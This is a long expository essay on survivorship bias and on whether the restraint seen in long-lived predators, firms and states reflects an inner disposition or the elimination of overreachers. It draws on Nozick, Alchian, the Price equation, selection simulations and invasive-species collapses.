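# Does the restraint of surviving species, firms and states show a tendency to hold back, or only that the overreaching ones are gone?

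## What is claimed about survivors, and what are the rival explanations?

Many long-lasting species, firms and states take less than they seem able to. Predator species live beside their prey for thousands of years, some old family firms borrow little through repeated booms, and large powers leave small neighbours unconquered. Some people infer that capable agents tend to limit themselves. The rival explanation is that those that took too much starved, went bankrupt or lost their wars, so observers today see only the survivors.

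Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the units that remain while ignoring the ones that have gone. In an old story, someone shows Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet of the fifth century BC, paintings of people whom the gods had saved from shipwreck. He answers that there are no paintings of the drowned, who were far more numerous. The bias can be corrected when someone has counted the losses. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage on returning aircraft to estimate which parts of a plane were most vulnerable to a hit. He could do this because the air force knew how many planes had not come back. Such counts are often poor or missing for extinct species, failed firms and vanished states.

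### From survivors to newcomers

The inference runs from an observation through an explanation to a forecast:

1. Observation: capable agents that have lasted are restrained.
2. Explanation: the best explanation of their restraint is an internal tendency to hold back.
3. Forecast: new capable agents (a start-up, a rising power, an AI system) will therefore probably be restrained too.

An example from anthropology is the belief that people in pre-industrial societies, who depended directly on the nature around them, respected and conserved it more than modern people do. Low (1994) described this belief as conventional wisdom. Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, reviewed the field studies and found that many accounts treat the survival of local animals alongside a people for centuries as sufficient proof that the people conserve them.

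Judging the inference requires defining four terms. A "unit" here is whatever survives or disappears as a whole, such as a population, a firm or a state.

| Term | Species | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach: taking or risking so much that the unit endangers its own survival, or that of what it depends on | A predator population eats its prey faster than the prey can breed | A bank borrows thirty dollars for each dollar of its own, so that a fall of about 3% in its assets wipes it out | A state attacks several stronger neighbours at once |
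| Restraint: taking or risking less than one could, whatever the cause | The predators leave catchable prey alive | The bank turns down loans that it could fund | The state leaves a weak neighbour its territory |
| Internal tendency: a disposition of the agent itself to hold back, which would show even if no overreaching rival had ever dropped out | The predators have small appetites, and would have them if no greedier population had ever starved | The partners dislike debt, and would dislike it in a market where no bank had ever failed | Officials and voters reject conquest, and would reject it if no conqueror had ever fallen |
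| Elimination, or winnowing: the removal of units through extinction, bankruptcy, conquest or withdrawal | The predators starve once the prey is gone | Creditors close the bank | A coalition occupies the state and divides it up |

Survivorship bias can leave the observation standing. The lasting banks may really be cautious banks. What it undermines is the explanation, because thorough elimination would have produced the same observation. Write E for the finding that survivors are restrained, T for the hypothesis that capable agents tend to limit themselves, and W for the hypothesis that they have no such tendency and that winnowing has removed the ones which overreached. By Bayes' rule:

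P(T | E) / P(W | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | W)] × [P(T) / P(W)]

If elimination has been thorough, E is about as probable under W as under T. The first bracket is then close to 1, so looking only at survivors should barely change the odds. How thorough elimination has to be depends on how fast overreaching units fail and how fast new ones arrive. The odds change only with evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than the other: how the failed units behaved, how young units behave before elimination has had time to reach them, or whether the same unit grows more careful over time.

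If a tendency to hold back doesn't explain the survivors' restraint, that restraint is no basis for predicting how newcomers will behave. Suppose that half of all new banks overreach and that all of those fail within twenty years. Every bank older than twenty years is then restrained, but a bank that opens tomorrow still has an even chance of overreaching. The survivors are a poor sample of new banks because the ones that overreached are missing.

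### A classroom, a filter and a road out of Chicago

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the standard illustration in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Every child in a room reads at third-grade level. A developmental explanation would be that each child reached that level through lessons and practice. It accounts for the make-up of the group by how each member came to be as it is. A selectional explanation would be that the school admitted only children who already read at that level, which accounts for the group by who was let in or kept out. Testing every child in the room would give the same scores either way, so a visitor would learn more by asking about the children the school turned away, or by watching what happens to a child who gets in without taking the test.

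Each child in the selected classroom still learned to read somehow, so each has a developmental history. The two explanations therefore compete only over why the whole room is alike, not over any one child. Whether selection can also explain why a particular individual has its traits is a separate dispute. Sober argued that it cannot, and Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, argued that a prominent critic had not addressed Sober's actual claim.

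Robert Nozick made the same point more generally in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). While discussing how a state could arise without anyone intending it, he collected examples of what he called invisible-hand explanations, in which a process produces an orderly pattern that nobody aimed at. He distinguished two such processes. A filter lets through only the things that fit the pattern and destroys or excludes the rest. In an equilibrium process, nothing has to be removed. Each part adjusts to its local conditions, which changes the conditions of its neighbours, and the adjustments together make up the pattern. One of his examples was the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people who want about 55% of their neighbours to belong to their own group keep moving house until the city is almost completely segregated.

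Nozick also argued that a filter can explain why every member of a group has some property. If a filter destroys any firm that is not restrained, it explains why all century-old firms are restrained. A researcher could write the history of each firm, finding a frugal founder in one and a strict lender in another, without explaining this uniformity, because the histories would not explain why only these firms still exist. Nozick added that someone could know why every member of a group has a property while having no idea why any single member has it.

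The argument limits the elimination hypothesis as much as it supports it. Elimination explains why there are no reckless old firms, but it does not settle why any given survivor is cautious. Some survivors may have a real internal disposition to hold back. The forecast about newcomers, however, requires that capable agents as such have this disposition, which the caution of survivors cannot establish.

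Nozick (1994) later restated the idea in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* and extended it to whole societies. He supposed that a pattern arises at random in some societies and that a filter eliminates every society without it. All the remaining societies would then share the pattern, and what their individual members wanted would not explain why. He gave no historical case, so his argument shows only that elimination could work this way on states. Historians would have to find out whether it has.

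Nozick counted an argument by the economist Armen Alchian, published a generation earlier, among his filters. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago and choose their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An onlooker might call their drivers wise or foresighted, but they were just lucky. Alchian wrote that survivors may seem to have adapted to the environment when "the environment has adopted them". If the petrol then moves to another road, the cars stranded there start moving again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

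One way to tell the hypotheses apart is to follow the same firms through a credit squeeze. A selectional account predicts that the mix of firms will change when conditions change, but not that any single firm will. If the group's average debt falls only because indebted firms closed, the cause is selection. If individual firms paid down their debts, at least part of the change was developmental, meaning that the firms themselves changed.

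Long survival is weak evidence of good character, even when the survivors are very old. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand. The chance that a pair has not yet come back to level after t tosses is roughly √(2/(πt)), so a game a hundred times as long leaves a tenth as many pairs. (The formula gives nearer 80 and 8 than Alchian's figures, but this doesn't affect his argument.) A pair that has played for ten years is also much less likely to finish tomorrow than a pair that started this morning, because one player is by now far ahead,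 and from outside this looks like soundness. Alchian concluded that nothing follows from a business's hundred years of survival until one knows how many businesses started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were.

Alchian himself qualified the argument in two ways. First, he began with a model of pure chance, then added back firms that experiment and imitate. A firm that copies survivors changes its own behaviour, even if it learned from other firms' failures, so elimination and learning can work together. Second, he noted that firms survive by doing better than their actual competitors, and that in a very uncertain world the profits may go to the "venturesome and lucky" more than to the careful. Elimination therefore favours restraint only where overreach is what causes failure.

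### When holding back is neither winnowing nor disposition

Survivors may take little for reasons other than a tendency to hold back or the elimination of those that overreached. An agent may lack the means to take more, or it may have the means but no opportunity, like a hunter with a good rifle and nobody to sell the surplus meat to. Other agents may also stop it. If an agent lacked the means, it is false to say that it was restrained in the sense defined above, because it could not have taken more. If it lacked the opportunity or others stopped it, it may have been restrained, but it is a mistake to look for the cause inside the agent.

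Anthropologists have examined this question more carefully than most, because they had to decide what counts as conservation. In 1982 Eugene Hunn introduced the term "epiphenomenal conservation" for a people's light use of a resource that is a by-product of something else. According to Smith and Wishnie, the usual proposed causes are low population density, low demand and limited technology. They think that calling the result conservation is a mistake about causes. The word implies that the practice exists because it prevents a depletion that would otherwise occur.

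There have been two main attempts to define conservation. Michael Alvard, in *Conservation by native peoples* (1994), contrasted it with foraging theory's prediction that hunters maximise their short-term rate of harvest. He held that a hunter conserves when he gives something up now in exchange for sustainable harvests later. Smith and Wishnie thought this sacrifice neither sufficient nor necessary. Hunters may spare animals so that the herd gathers in large numbers, or stay out of a rich valley because enemies hunt there, and in both cases they give up game without meaning to conserve it. A farmer who ploughs along the contour of a slope may save the soil without giving up anything. Smith and Wishnie instead counted a practice as conservation only if it prevents or reduces depletion and is designed to do so.

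In the second part of the test, Smith and Wishnie let "designed" cover selection as well as conscious intention. If a practice spread because the groups that followed it died out less often, it counts as designed to conserve, even if the people concerned believe they are only placating spirits. The test can therefore separate conservation from accident, but it can't show whether a people's habits come from a tendency to hold back or from the elimination of groups that lacked them. Smith and Wishnie doubted that selection often produces such practices, since the benefits of conserving come late and often go to neighbours who conserved nothing.

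Two cases discussed by Smith and Wishnie show how much evidence it takes to establish restraint. Kayapó honey-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon leave some honey, pollen and brood in the hive for a deity who encourages the bees to return. It is doubtful that this helps the bees, because the gatherers fell the tree to reach the hive, which destroys a nesting site and exposes what remains to predators on the ground. The evidence is stronger for the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en of the Pacific Northwest, whose chiefs regulated mountain goat hunting and whose groups defended hunting territories. The goats breed slowly and stay in one place, so unregulated hunters could easily have wiped them out, and the traditional economy had no adequate substitute for the wool. But the study that Smith and Wishnie drew on gave no figures for the hunting or for the goats.

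Overall, they found that sustainable use is widespread in small-scale societies and deliberate conservation is rare. Conservation seems rare partly because it is hard to prove. A ruined stock is quick evidence that people did not conserve it, but a healthy stock could have many explanations. To show conservation, someone has to establish that people's practices protected the stock and were designed to do so, and almost none of the cases they gathered had good enough data to establish even the protection. So "rare" should probably be read as "rarely demonstrated". The finding is still a reason not to treat people's coexistence with a healthy stock as proof that they are disposed to conserve it.

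Coexistence also has a survivorship problem among the prey, because the animals that live beside a hunting people today are the ones that withstood the hunting. Smith and Wishnie mention recent work suggesting that people who burned the vegetation when they colonised Australia, about 50,000 years ago, set off a chain of habitat changes and the extinction of many large animals. Whatever caused the extinctions, later generations lived among the species that were left, so their long coexistence with those species is weak evidence of how the first arrivals behaved.

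Checks imposed by others are the easiest of these causes to mistake for a tendency to hold back. Villages in many parts of the world have managed pastures, forests, irrigation water and fisheries in common for generations, and some show good evidence of effective conservation. The successful systems typically have rules about who may take how much, people who watch for violations, and penalties. Smith and Wishnie concluded that the guards would be unnecessary if the villagers held back of their own accord. But while the limit is external to the individual herder, it is internal to the village, which makes the rules and provides the guards.

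Nozick described the equivalent among armed organisations. He imagined a world of private protection agencies. If one turned to plunder, the others could unite against it and people could refuse to deal with its clients, although he thought such a boycott would work only on very optimistic assumptions. An agency that kept the peace under those conditions might be peaceable by nature, or it might have held back only because it expected too many opponents.

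These causes matter for the forecast because greater capability removes some of them. Smith and Wishnie listed conditions that make deliberate conservation less likely to emerge or last, including strong demand from outside markets, new technology, migration into unfamiliar habitats and the ease of moving production elsewhere. Several of these conditions arise when an agent has just become more powerful. If a people used its forest lightly because it had only stone axes and no buyers, nothing would hold it back once it had steel axes and a road to market. An observer who had attributed the light use to character would have predicted that it would continue.

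## How much restraint can elimination alone produce?

In a hypothetical population of a thousand units, half are restrained, half overreach, and none ever changes its behavior. A unit's hazard, the probability that it disappears in the next period if it still exists, is 2% for the restrained units and 10% for the overreachers. On average, 490 restrained units and 450 overreachers survive the first period, so the restrained share rises from 50% to about 52%. After twenty periods, about 334 restrained units and 61 overreachers remain. The restrained share is then about 85%, although no unit has become more careful.

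Odds make the sum shorter. Each period multiplies the odds of restraint, meaning the number of restrained units divided by the number of overreaching ones, by the ratio of the two survival rates:

odds after t periods = odds at the start × (0.98 / 0.90)^t

The ratio is about 1.09, so twenty rounds turn even odds into 5.5 to 1. The odds shift much faster when the gap between the hazards is wider. The table shows the restrained share of the survivors when the mix starts even and the restrained units' hazard stays at 2%.

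| Hazard of overreachers | After 10 periods | After 20 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 53% | 55% | 63% |
| 10% | 70% | 85% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Elimination alone can explain almost universal restraint if overreach is very dangerous or the process has run for a long time. If overreach adds only one percentage point to the risk of elimination in each period, the restrained share takes more than 200 periods to reach 90%.

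These figures also show how much a restrained survivor should count as evidence. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that all capable agents hold back. Picking one survivor after twenty periods and finding it restrained should multiply the odds of that hypothesis by 1/0.85, or about 1.2. Finding ten restrained survivors in ten picks should multiply them by about 5, because elimination alone would produce that result only 19% of the time. After fifty periods, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.15.

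The starting mix matters as much as the hazards. If only 1% of the units had been restrained at the start, their share after twenty periods would be about 5%. If none had been restrained, none would be after any number of periods, because elimination cannot make a new kind of unit.

Newcomers limit how much restraint elimination can produce. If a new unit replaces every one that disappears, and half of the new units overreach, the restrained share reaches 74% after twenty periods and levels off at 83%. At that point overreachers arrive as fast as they disappear, so some units are always overreachers that have not failed yet.

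As elimination thins a group, the group also seems to grow safer. In the thousand-unit example, the average hazard falls from 6% to about 3% over twenty periods, though no unit's own hazard changes. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) worked through many such cases in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. In the simplest, 80% of a group have a constant hazard of 6% and the rest have one of 1%. The group's hazard starts at 5% and falls towards 1% as the riskier members drop out. They applied this to released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. The same curve would appear if some had reformed on the day of release, the others never would, and nobody's risk changed afterwards, so the curve alone doesn't show that former prisoners gradually settle down.

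### When survivors that overreach grow faster

So far every surviving unit has kept its size. But overreach usually brings some gain, or few would try it. If each overreacher that survives a period grows by 10% and restrained units do not grow, the overreachers' total size is multiplied by 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99 each period, and the restrained units' total by 0.98. The overreachers' share of the population now rises from half to about 55% after twenty periods and 73% after a hundred.

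In general, with hazards h and growth rates g, overreach gains ground whenever

(1 − h of overreachers) × (1 + g of overreachers) > (1 − h of restrained) × (1 + g of restrained)

With hazards of 10% and 2%, the break-even point is a growth advantage of 8.9% per period.

The effect of elimination depends on whether growth enlarges existing units or creates new ones. If the units themselves get bigger, as banks do, then after twenty periods 85% of the surviving banks are still restrained, but the reckless 15% have each grown to almost seven times their original size and together hold 55% of the assets. Elimination would therefore seem to favour caution to a researcher who counted banks, but recklessness to one who counted assets. Because growth in size creates no new units, the reckless banks' advantage cannot last for ever in a finite population. After eighty periods there is about a nine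 in ten chance that all 500 of the original overreachers have gone, along with their assets, much as a gambler who stakes everything each round can have good average winnings and still end up ruined. If growth instead means founding new units (offspring, branches that become independent, imitators), then overreachers' share of the number of units rises too.

Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, separated the two effects in a worked example about domestic fowl. A gene's frequency first falls by eight percentage points because its carriers have fewer offspring, and then by another seven because embryos with the gene are more likely to die before hatching. Both effects reduce the gene's frequency, but with overreach they may well work in opposite directions, and a study that looks only at failures will miss one of them.

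### Six conditions

The 85% depends on assumptions that the example made without comment. Elimination produces a lot of restraint only under these conditions:

1. There are many units. With one unit of each type, the restrained one is the sole survivor after twenty periods in 59% of cases. In 29% of cases nothing is left at all, and in the rest the overreacher is still there.
2. The differences between units last. If every survivor picked its type at random again each period, elimination would raise the restrained share to 52% and the new picks would bring it back to 50%, for ever.
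3. The hazard falls on the overreacher itself. On a shared fishing ground the greediest boat takes the largest catch, but every boat suffers when the fish run out. If both types had a hazard of 10%, 88% of all units would disappear in twenty periods and the mix would not move.
4. The damage stays local. A reckless bank may be the first to fail and still ruin careful banks that lent to it. If such losses raised the restrained units' hazard from 2% to 9%, their share after twenty periods would be 56% instead of 85%. If one failure could destroy every unit, no population would remain in which the mix could shift.
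5. There is enough time, given the size of the gap between the hazards.
6. Overreachers that survive don't grow so much faster than restrained units that their growth outweighs their failures.

These conditions are matters of degree, and whether predators, banks, states or AI systems meet them has to be checked case by case. The condition that differences must last is easy to overlook for organisations, because their staff and strategy turn over. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) made it an explicit requirement in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*. They identified routines, the rules and habits that a firm keeps as people come and go, as the feature of firms stable enough for elimination to act on. A bank whose lending policy changes with each chief executive has no lasting type, so we can infer little from its failure about which policies the remaining banks will follow in ten years.

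Hodgson and Knudsen use Price's term "subset selection" for pure elimination, in which the survivors are a subset of the original population. They contrast this with generative selection, where units also leave imperfect copies of themselves, as animals do. The copies supply new variety, so generative selection can go on indefinitely, whereas subset selection stops once it has used up the original variety. In the thousand-unit example, about a hundred restrained units and probably no overreachers remain after eighty periods. Units still fail at 2% a period, but these failures no longer change the mix, and the survivors can never become more restrained than the most restrained units were at the start.

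Elimination also doesn't have to favour anything desirable. In one of Hodgson and Knudsen's illustrations, a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, which raises the average speed. An avalanche might kill reindeer at random or even take the fastest, and a dictator might close the most efficient firms. Hodgson and Knudsen think the pattern also applies to industries, nation states and whole civilisations, but they insist that explaining a difference in survival requires showing what removed the units and why it removed those ones. Suppose a government rescues firms whose owners it knows, and those owners happen to be cautious. Careful firms would then outlive reckless ones, and the survival figures would look the same as if debt had killed the reckless firms.

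### Dividing the change between elimination and reform

Real firms and states do change their behavior, so an observed rise in restraint may be partly elimination and partly reform. The final restrained share does not show how much each contributed. Suppose the two types had the same hazard, and 5.7% of the surviving overreachers became restrained each period. After twenty periods the restrained share would again be about 85%, but entirely through reform.

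The population geneticist George Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, announced a mathematical treatment of selection that makes it possible to separate the two. In the notation of *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, a later philosophical study, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ/w̄, zᵢ) + E(wᵢδᵢ)/w̄

Here zᵢ is the trait of unit i at the start of the period. For restraint, zᵢ is 1 if the unit is restrained and 0 if it overreaches, so the average z̄ is the restrained share and Δz̄ is the change in that share. wᵢ is how much of unit i there is at the end compared with the start, so it is 0 for a unit that disappeared and 1 for one that survived at the same size, and w̄ is its average. δᵢ is the change in the unit's own trait, which is 1 for an overreacher that reforms, −1 for a restrained unit that starts to overreach and 0 for one that stays the same. In genetics,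 where the equation is mostly used, δ is the difference between a parent's trait and what it passes on.

The covariance term measures the contribution of elimination, plus that of growth if units grow at different rates. It is positive when restrained units survive more often than others. If units are not weighted by size, it equals the average starting restraint of the survivors minus that of all units. The expectation term measures the contribution of change within units, which in the same simple case is the average change in restraint among the survivors.

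Price illustrated selection with a row of flasks in a paper he wrote around 1971, which was published two decades after his death (Price 1995). Each flask holds a solution of a different strength and has an empty beaker beside it. Someone pours a lot from the strong flasks and a little from the weak ones. The average strength is now higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks, although the liquid from each flask is as strong as before. If some of the liquid also grew stronger on the way into the beaker, that would add a further change, which Price called property change.

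Of the thousand units, 490 restrained ones and 450 overreachers survive the first period. If 5% of the surviving overreachers then reform, an average of 22.5 units, the restrained share rises from 50% to 54.5%. Of the 940 survivors, 52.1% were restrained at the start, so elimination added about 2.1 percentage points. Reform added 22.5/940, or about 2.4 points, which is slightly more than elimination added even though the overreachers' hazard was five times that of the restrained units.

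If reform continues at that rate for twenty periods, the restrained share reaches 95%. Elimination accounts for about 21 points of the total rise and reform for about 24. Elimination alone would have added 35 points, but it adds less here because some overreachers that would have failed reformed in time.

The two terms can also cancel out. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a species of fish whose fat members die sooner. Every fish may keep gaining weight after age three, but if the deaths of the fattest keep the average weight of four-year-olds the same as that of three-year-olds, an observer will wrongly conclude that fish stop growing at three. Among the thousand units, if about 4% of the surviving restrained ones stopped being restrained in the first period, this would offset the effect of elimination, and the restrained share would stay at 50%. A population's level of restraint may therefore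 hold steady even while its members keep becoming more reckless and failing as a result.

To fill in the equation, a researcher needs the starting trait of every unit, including those that later failed. Records of the survivors alone are enough to calculate the internal-change term, which is the average change among survivors, but not the covariance term. Neither term covers newcomers with no predecessor in the starting population, so the researcher has to count them separately.

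Even with complete figures, researchers cannot tell from the Price equation alone what caused a change in restraint. Frank (2012) describes the equation as splitting change into natural selection and everything else. The second part, the internal-change term, includes debt cuts that a regulator forces on a bank, so a large value does not by itself establish an internal tendency to hold back.

The covariance term has its own weaknesses. In a small population it will rarely be exactly zero, because a few restrained units will have been lucky or unlucky. It also doesn't distinguish a trait that protects its owner from one that merely accompanies protection. Price gives the example of a prospector who picks out ore by the colour of its gold. If silver tends to occur in the same ore, his samples will also be rich in silver, though he never looked for it. Restraint could be selected in the same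 incidental way. If remote islands protect their inhabitants from invasion and also give them few chances to conquer anyone, island states will survive more often and look peaceful, even though their peacefulness didn't help them survive.

### Lasting luck and the oldest survivors

In the two-type population, the longer a unit has survived, the more likely it is to be restrained, with the probability reaching 85% after twenty periods and 99% after fifty. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, found conditions under which studying the oldest survivors is a bad way to learn which traits help survival, although the two-type result seems to support doing so.

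They simulated 50 firms, each with a performance equal to its skill plus its luck. Skill was equally likely to be 1 or 0. A firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it for life, like a company that launched the right product in the right month and then lived off its customer base. In each period the worst-performing 10% of firms left and were replaced by new ones, half of them skilled. When luck followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of skilled firms rose over time. When luck came from a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended close to the 50% where it had started. A firm that had survived 100 periods was then less likely to be skilled than one that had survived 20.

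As the worst firms keep leaving, the performance a firm needs in order to stay keeps rising. Skill helps a firm meet a moderate standard, but if luck has a long tail, only firms with extraordinary luck meet a very high one, and one point of skill makes hardly any difference next to such luck. Denrell and colleagues call a distribution long-tailed if a draw that exceeds some very high value almost certainly exceeds that value plus one as well. With normally distributed luck, skilled firms make up 76% of those that score above 1 and 94% of those that score above 3. With the long-tailed distribution from the simulation, they make up 67% above 1, 59% above 3 and 53% above 10.

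There is a decline, and not just a levelling off, because skilled survivors are more likely than unskilled ones to be just above the bar. An unskilled firm that has lasted must have had excellent luck, so it is probably far above the bar. A skilled firm may have survived the early rounds on skill and middling luck, which leaves it likely to fail when the bar rises. For a while, skilled firms therefore fail at a higher rate than the remaining unskilled ones. Average performance keeps rising throughout, so an observer would not notice the decline from the industry's results.

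The effect vanishes if luck is drawn afresh every period, because each period is then a separate test and surviving a hundred of them provides a hundred pieces of evidence of a firm's skill. If luck lasts, surviving that long amounts to passing a single test with a rising pass mark. Copying removes the effect only if it is nearly perfect. When new firms had a 90% chance of copying a survivor's level of skill, the share of skilled firms still eventually declined.

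The decline also requires that firms survive by beating other firms. If every firm above a fixed level stays, the skilled share never falls. Elimination in the two-type calculation is of this second kind, because a unit's hazard depends only on its own type, and it faces a new draw each period. A predator that starves when it has eaten its prey, or a bank that fails when its assets fall by 3%, is closer to the two-type calculation. Firms in a market where customers flock to the biggest network, or academics competing for a shrinking number of posts, are closer to the simulation. Denrell and colleagues also limit their result to fields where luck can outweigh skill. Sprinting is not one of them, since luck can't get someone who normally runs 100 metres in 15 seconds under 10, so the survivors of many rounds really are fast.

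Denrell and colleagues deliberately kept skill separate from risk-taking, so their result is not directly about restraint. If restraint replaces skill as the trait that improves performance, the very oldest survivors would be a poorer guide to the value of restraint than middle-aged ones. Overreach also tends to produce both more disasters and more triumphs, which makes the oldest survivors an even poorer guide. Suppose there are equal numbers of restrained and overreaching firms, and that lasting performance is normally distributed in each group. Restrained firms average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while overreaching firms average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Among firms above a bar of −2, which removes only bad failures, 56% are restrained. Among those above 3, only about 3% are. As the bar rises, elimination goes from favouring restraint to leaving almost only lucky overreaching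 firms, even though overreach is worse on average.

So a very old unit is probably a restrained one if each period brings a new danger that is the same for everybody. But if early luck lasts and the standard keeps rising, it may have survived because it took a huge risk once and won. The benefits of that luck may also be lost in a move. Denrell and colleagues suggest this as one reason why star employees often do worse after another organisation hires them: the new employer gets the skill, but not the good fortune that had built up around the star.

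## Do predators and parasites that overexploit their food die out?

The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators evolve to be prudent, catching enough prey to sustain their population but not so much that the prey runs out and the predators starve. He had compared measurements of how much energy passes from one level of a food chain to the next. The figures from the wild were close to the best that experimenters could achieve by harvesting grazing animals in the laboratory, so wild predators seemed to harvest their prey efficiently.

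John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected in 1973 that this theory relied on group selection. In group selection, a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast or outbreed other groups, even though it harms the individuals that carry it. They thought this was unlikely, and most biologists came to agree.

### Why the individual that takes more gains

An individual's success in a group has two components, as Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, explains. It gains by outcompeting its neighbours, and it gets a share of whatever the whole group produces. Suppose that ten unrelated animals share a patch of food. Each feeds at an intensity z between 0 and 1, and the harder they feed on average, the less the patch produces:

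success of one animal = (its own z / average z) × (1 − average z)

If all ten feed at 0.5, each has a success of 0.5. If one goes up to 0.6, its success rises to about 0.58 and the success of each of the others falls to 0.48. One can keep raising its own success by feeding harder until all ten feed at 0.9, when each has a success of 0.1.

Within a group, then, the animal that takes more does better than its neighbours until the food is gone. Prudence can spread only if greedy groups fail, and prudent groups replace them, faster than greedy individuals take over the prudent groups from inside. (The groups here are local populations, not whole species.)

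The result changes if neighbours are alike. If all ten animals were copies of one founder, none could gain at the expense of a more restrained neighbour, and a group with a greedy founder would do worse than a group with a restrained one. Biologists call the tendency of similar individuals to live together "positive assortment". According to *In the Light of Evolution* (2011), a volume on cooperation and conflict, most explanations of altruism rely on it, and restraint in using shared food is a form of altruism.

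The objection that prudence would need group selection has weakened since 1973, although an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Ecology* still made it in 2008. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) gives two reasons. First, in many models where one predator and one prey species live in separate patches, the predator's attack rate evolves to a level that lets both species survive. Second, theorists have shown that group selection is mathematically equivalent to kin selection, which biologists accept more readily, wherever both apply. The objection is therefore no longer enough on its own, and the dispute is now about how quickly greedy populations fail and how quickly greed spreads within the others.

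### A simulated food web

Predators and prey coexist surprisingly widely. In a classic model with one species of each, they coexist without oscillating only if the predator's attack rate, roughly how fast it finds and kills prey, lies within about a tenfold range. The predator starves if the rate is below that range. If the rate is above it, both populations oscillate, and at higher rates the low points soon become so low that the prey dies out, followed by the predator. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg would expect the quantity that determines coexistence to vary by much more than a factor of 100, because animals hunt, hide and defend themselves so differently. They conclude that chance alone can't explain why so many pairs fall in the narrow range. The pattern could also arise if mismatched pairs were simply removed, without any predator evolving.

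The models with patches predict that predators will repeatedly wipe out the prey in one place and die off there, but ecologists rarely see this. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg therefore built a model in which consumers (predators or plant-eaters) have many kinds of food. It follows one patch of habitat, starting with 10 consumer species and 20 food species. At each step a new species arrives, equally likely to be a consumer or a food. The program lets the populations settle and then deletes any species that has become too rare. A new consumer inherits its overall attack rate, with a small mutation, from a consumer already present, but which foods it is good at catching is random.

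An aggressive consumer typically goes through four stages:

1. It invades easily, because a high attack rate brings in enough food in almost any community.
2. It exterminates its main food species. Its other foods keep its numbers high, so it kills the main one faster than that species can reproduce.
3. It hangs on with the poorer foods that remain. It now has about the same capacity to grow as a milder consumer, but it loses more when a rival eats the same foods.
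4. A competitor displaces it, or a further change in the community leaves it without enough food. In nature, a disease or a change in the weather could also finish it off.

When a predator or parasite dies out after overexploiting its main food, the loss of that food is the ultimate cause, but the immediate cause can be something a healthier population would have survived.

The researchers started runs with attack rates that differed by a factor of 100, and the average attack rate moved to the same level in all of them. Similar earlier simulations gave the same result with a factor of 10,000. At the level the runs reached, an individual of a newly arrived species would leave about 17 offspring on average if it had no rivals, or about 7 in a simplified version of the model. A species needs only slightly more than one to persist, so prudence here means that attack rates don't rise without limit,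 but consumers still take more than the bare minimum.

The researchers measured a population's success by the number of other patches it colonises, which is its colonisation rate multiplied by how long it lasts. A higher attack rate sped up colonisation, though with diminishing returns, and made the population die out sooner. The same trade-off between growth and hazard determined whether overreaching units became more common in the earlier calculations.

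Even in this model, elimination alone doesn't produce restraint. About 80% of mutations lower the attack rate, because the researchers assumed that most mutations damage a working trait. Without this bias, they note, attack rates would settle rather high, the number of food species would fall, and eventually all the consumers would die out. Aggressive consumers fail early, which removes most of the advantage of a high attack rate, and harmful mutations outweigh the advantage that remains.

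The main model also leaves out the process behind Maynard Smith and Slatkin's objection, in which a mutant with a higher attack rate spreads inside a prudent population. Each population in the model keeps a single attack rate for as long as it lasts. The researchers studied such mutants separately and found that the mutants did not fundamentally undermine the result. They still list evolution from one generation to the next among the features future simulations should include.

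### Invaders that boom and collapse

Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg's evidence from nature comes partly from invasive species, whose attack rates seem too high for the communities they enter. Their theory predicts that such a species will multiply quickly, deplete its food and level off, and later decline for reasons that seem unrelated to the food. They describe four well-studied cases.

| Invader | Growth and damage | Decline |
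|---|---|---|
| Comb jelly in the Black Sea | Reached more than 1 kg per square metre in 1989, while anchovies declined sharply | Fell about fivefold over three years, then sharply again in 1999 after the arrival of a predator that eats almost nothing else |
| Lionfish in the Bahamas and the northern Gulf of Mexico | Grew by 70.6% a year on 64 Bahamian reefs; field experiments showed that lionfish can wipe out local prey | Fell by up to 99% in four years on some Bahamian reefs, and by up to 77–79% in the Gulf in 2017–2019 |
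| Signal crayfish in 44 Swedish lakes | Grew rapidly in most lakes; in Finnish lakes the species depletes the small animals it eats | Collapsed in 41% of cases, after an average of 10.8 years, and did not recover |
| Argentine ant at 150 sites in New Zealand | Formed dense, aggressive populations; other ants became scarcer | Disappeared from 40% of sites after 10–18 years; many other populations shrank to one or two nests |

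The population figures are observations, but overexploitation as their cause is mostly inference. In the Black Sea, the new predator is an obvious explanation for the second fall, and the anchovy catch had recovered years earlier. Lionfish in the Gulf had a skin disease, although their numbers kept falling after it peaked. A theory that allows almost anything to cause the final collapse is hard to test with collapses alone, so signs that the food was depleted first are stronger evidence. The crayfish are a better case because the Swedish researchers considered and rejected predatory eels and crayfish plague as explanations, and suggested overexploitation as the likely one. A separate study of the Argentine ant found that the ants ate highest in the food chain at the front of the invasion and lower the longer they had occupied a site, as one would expect if they had used up their prey.

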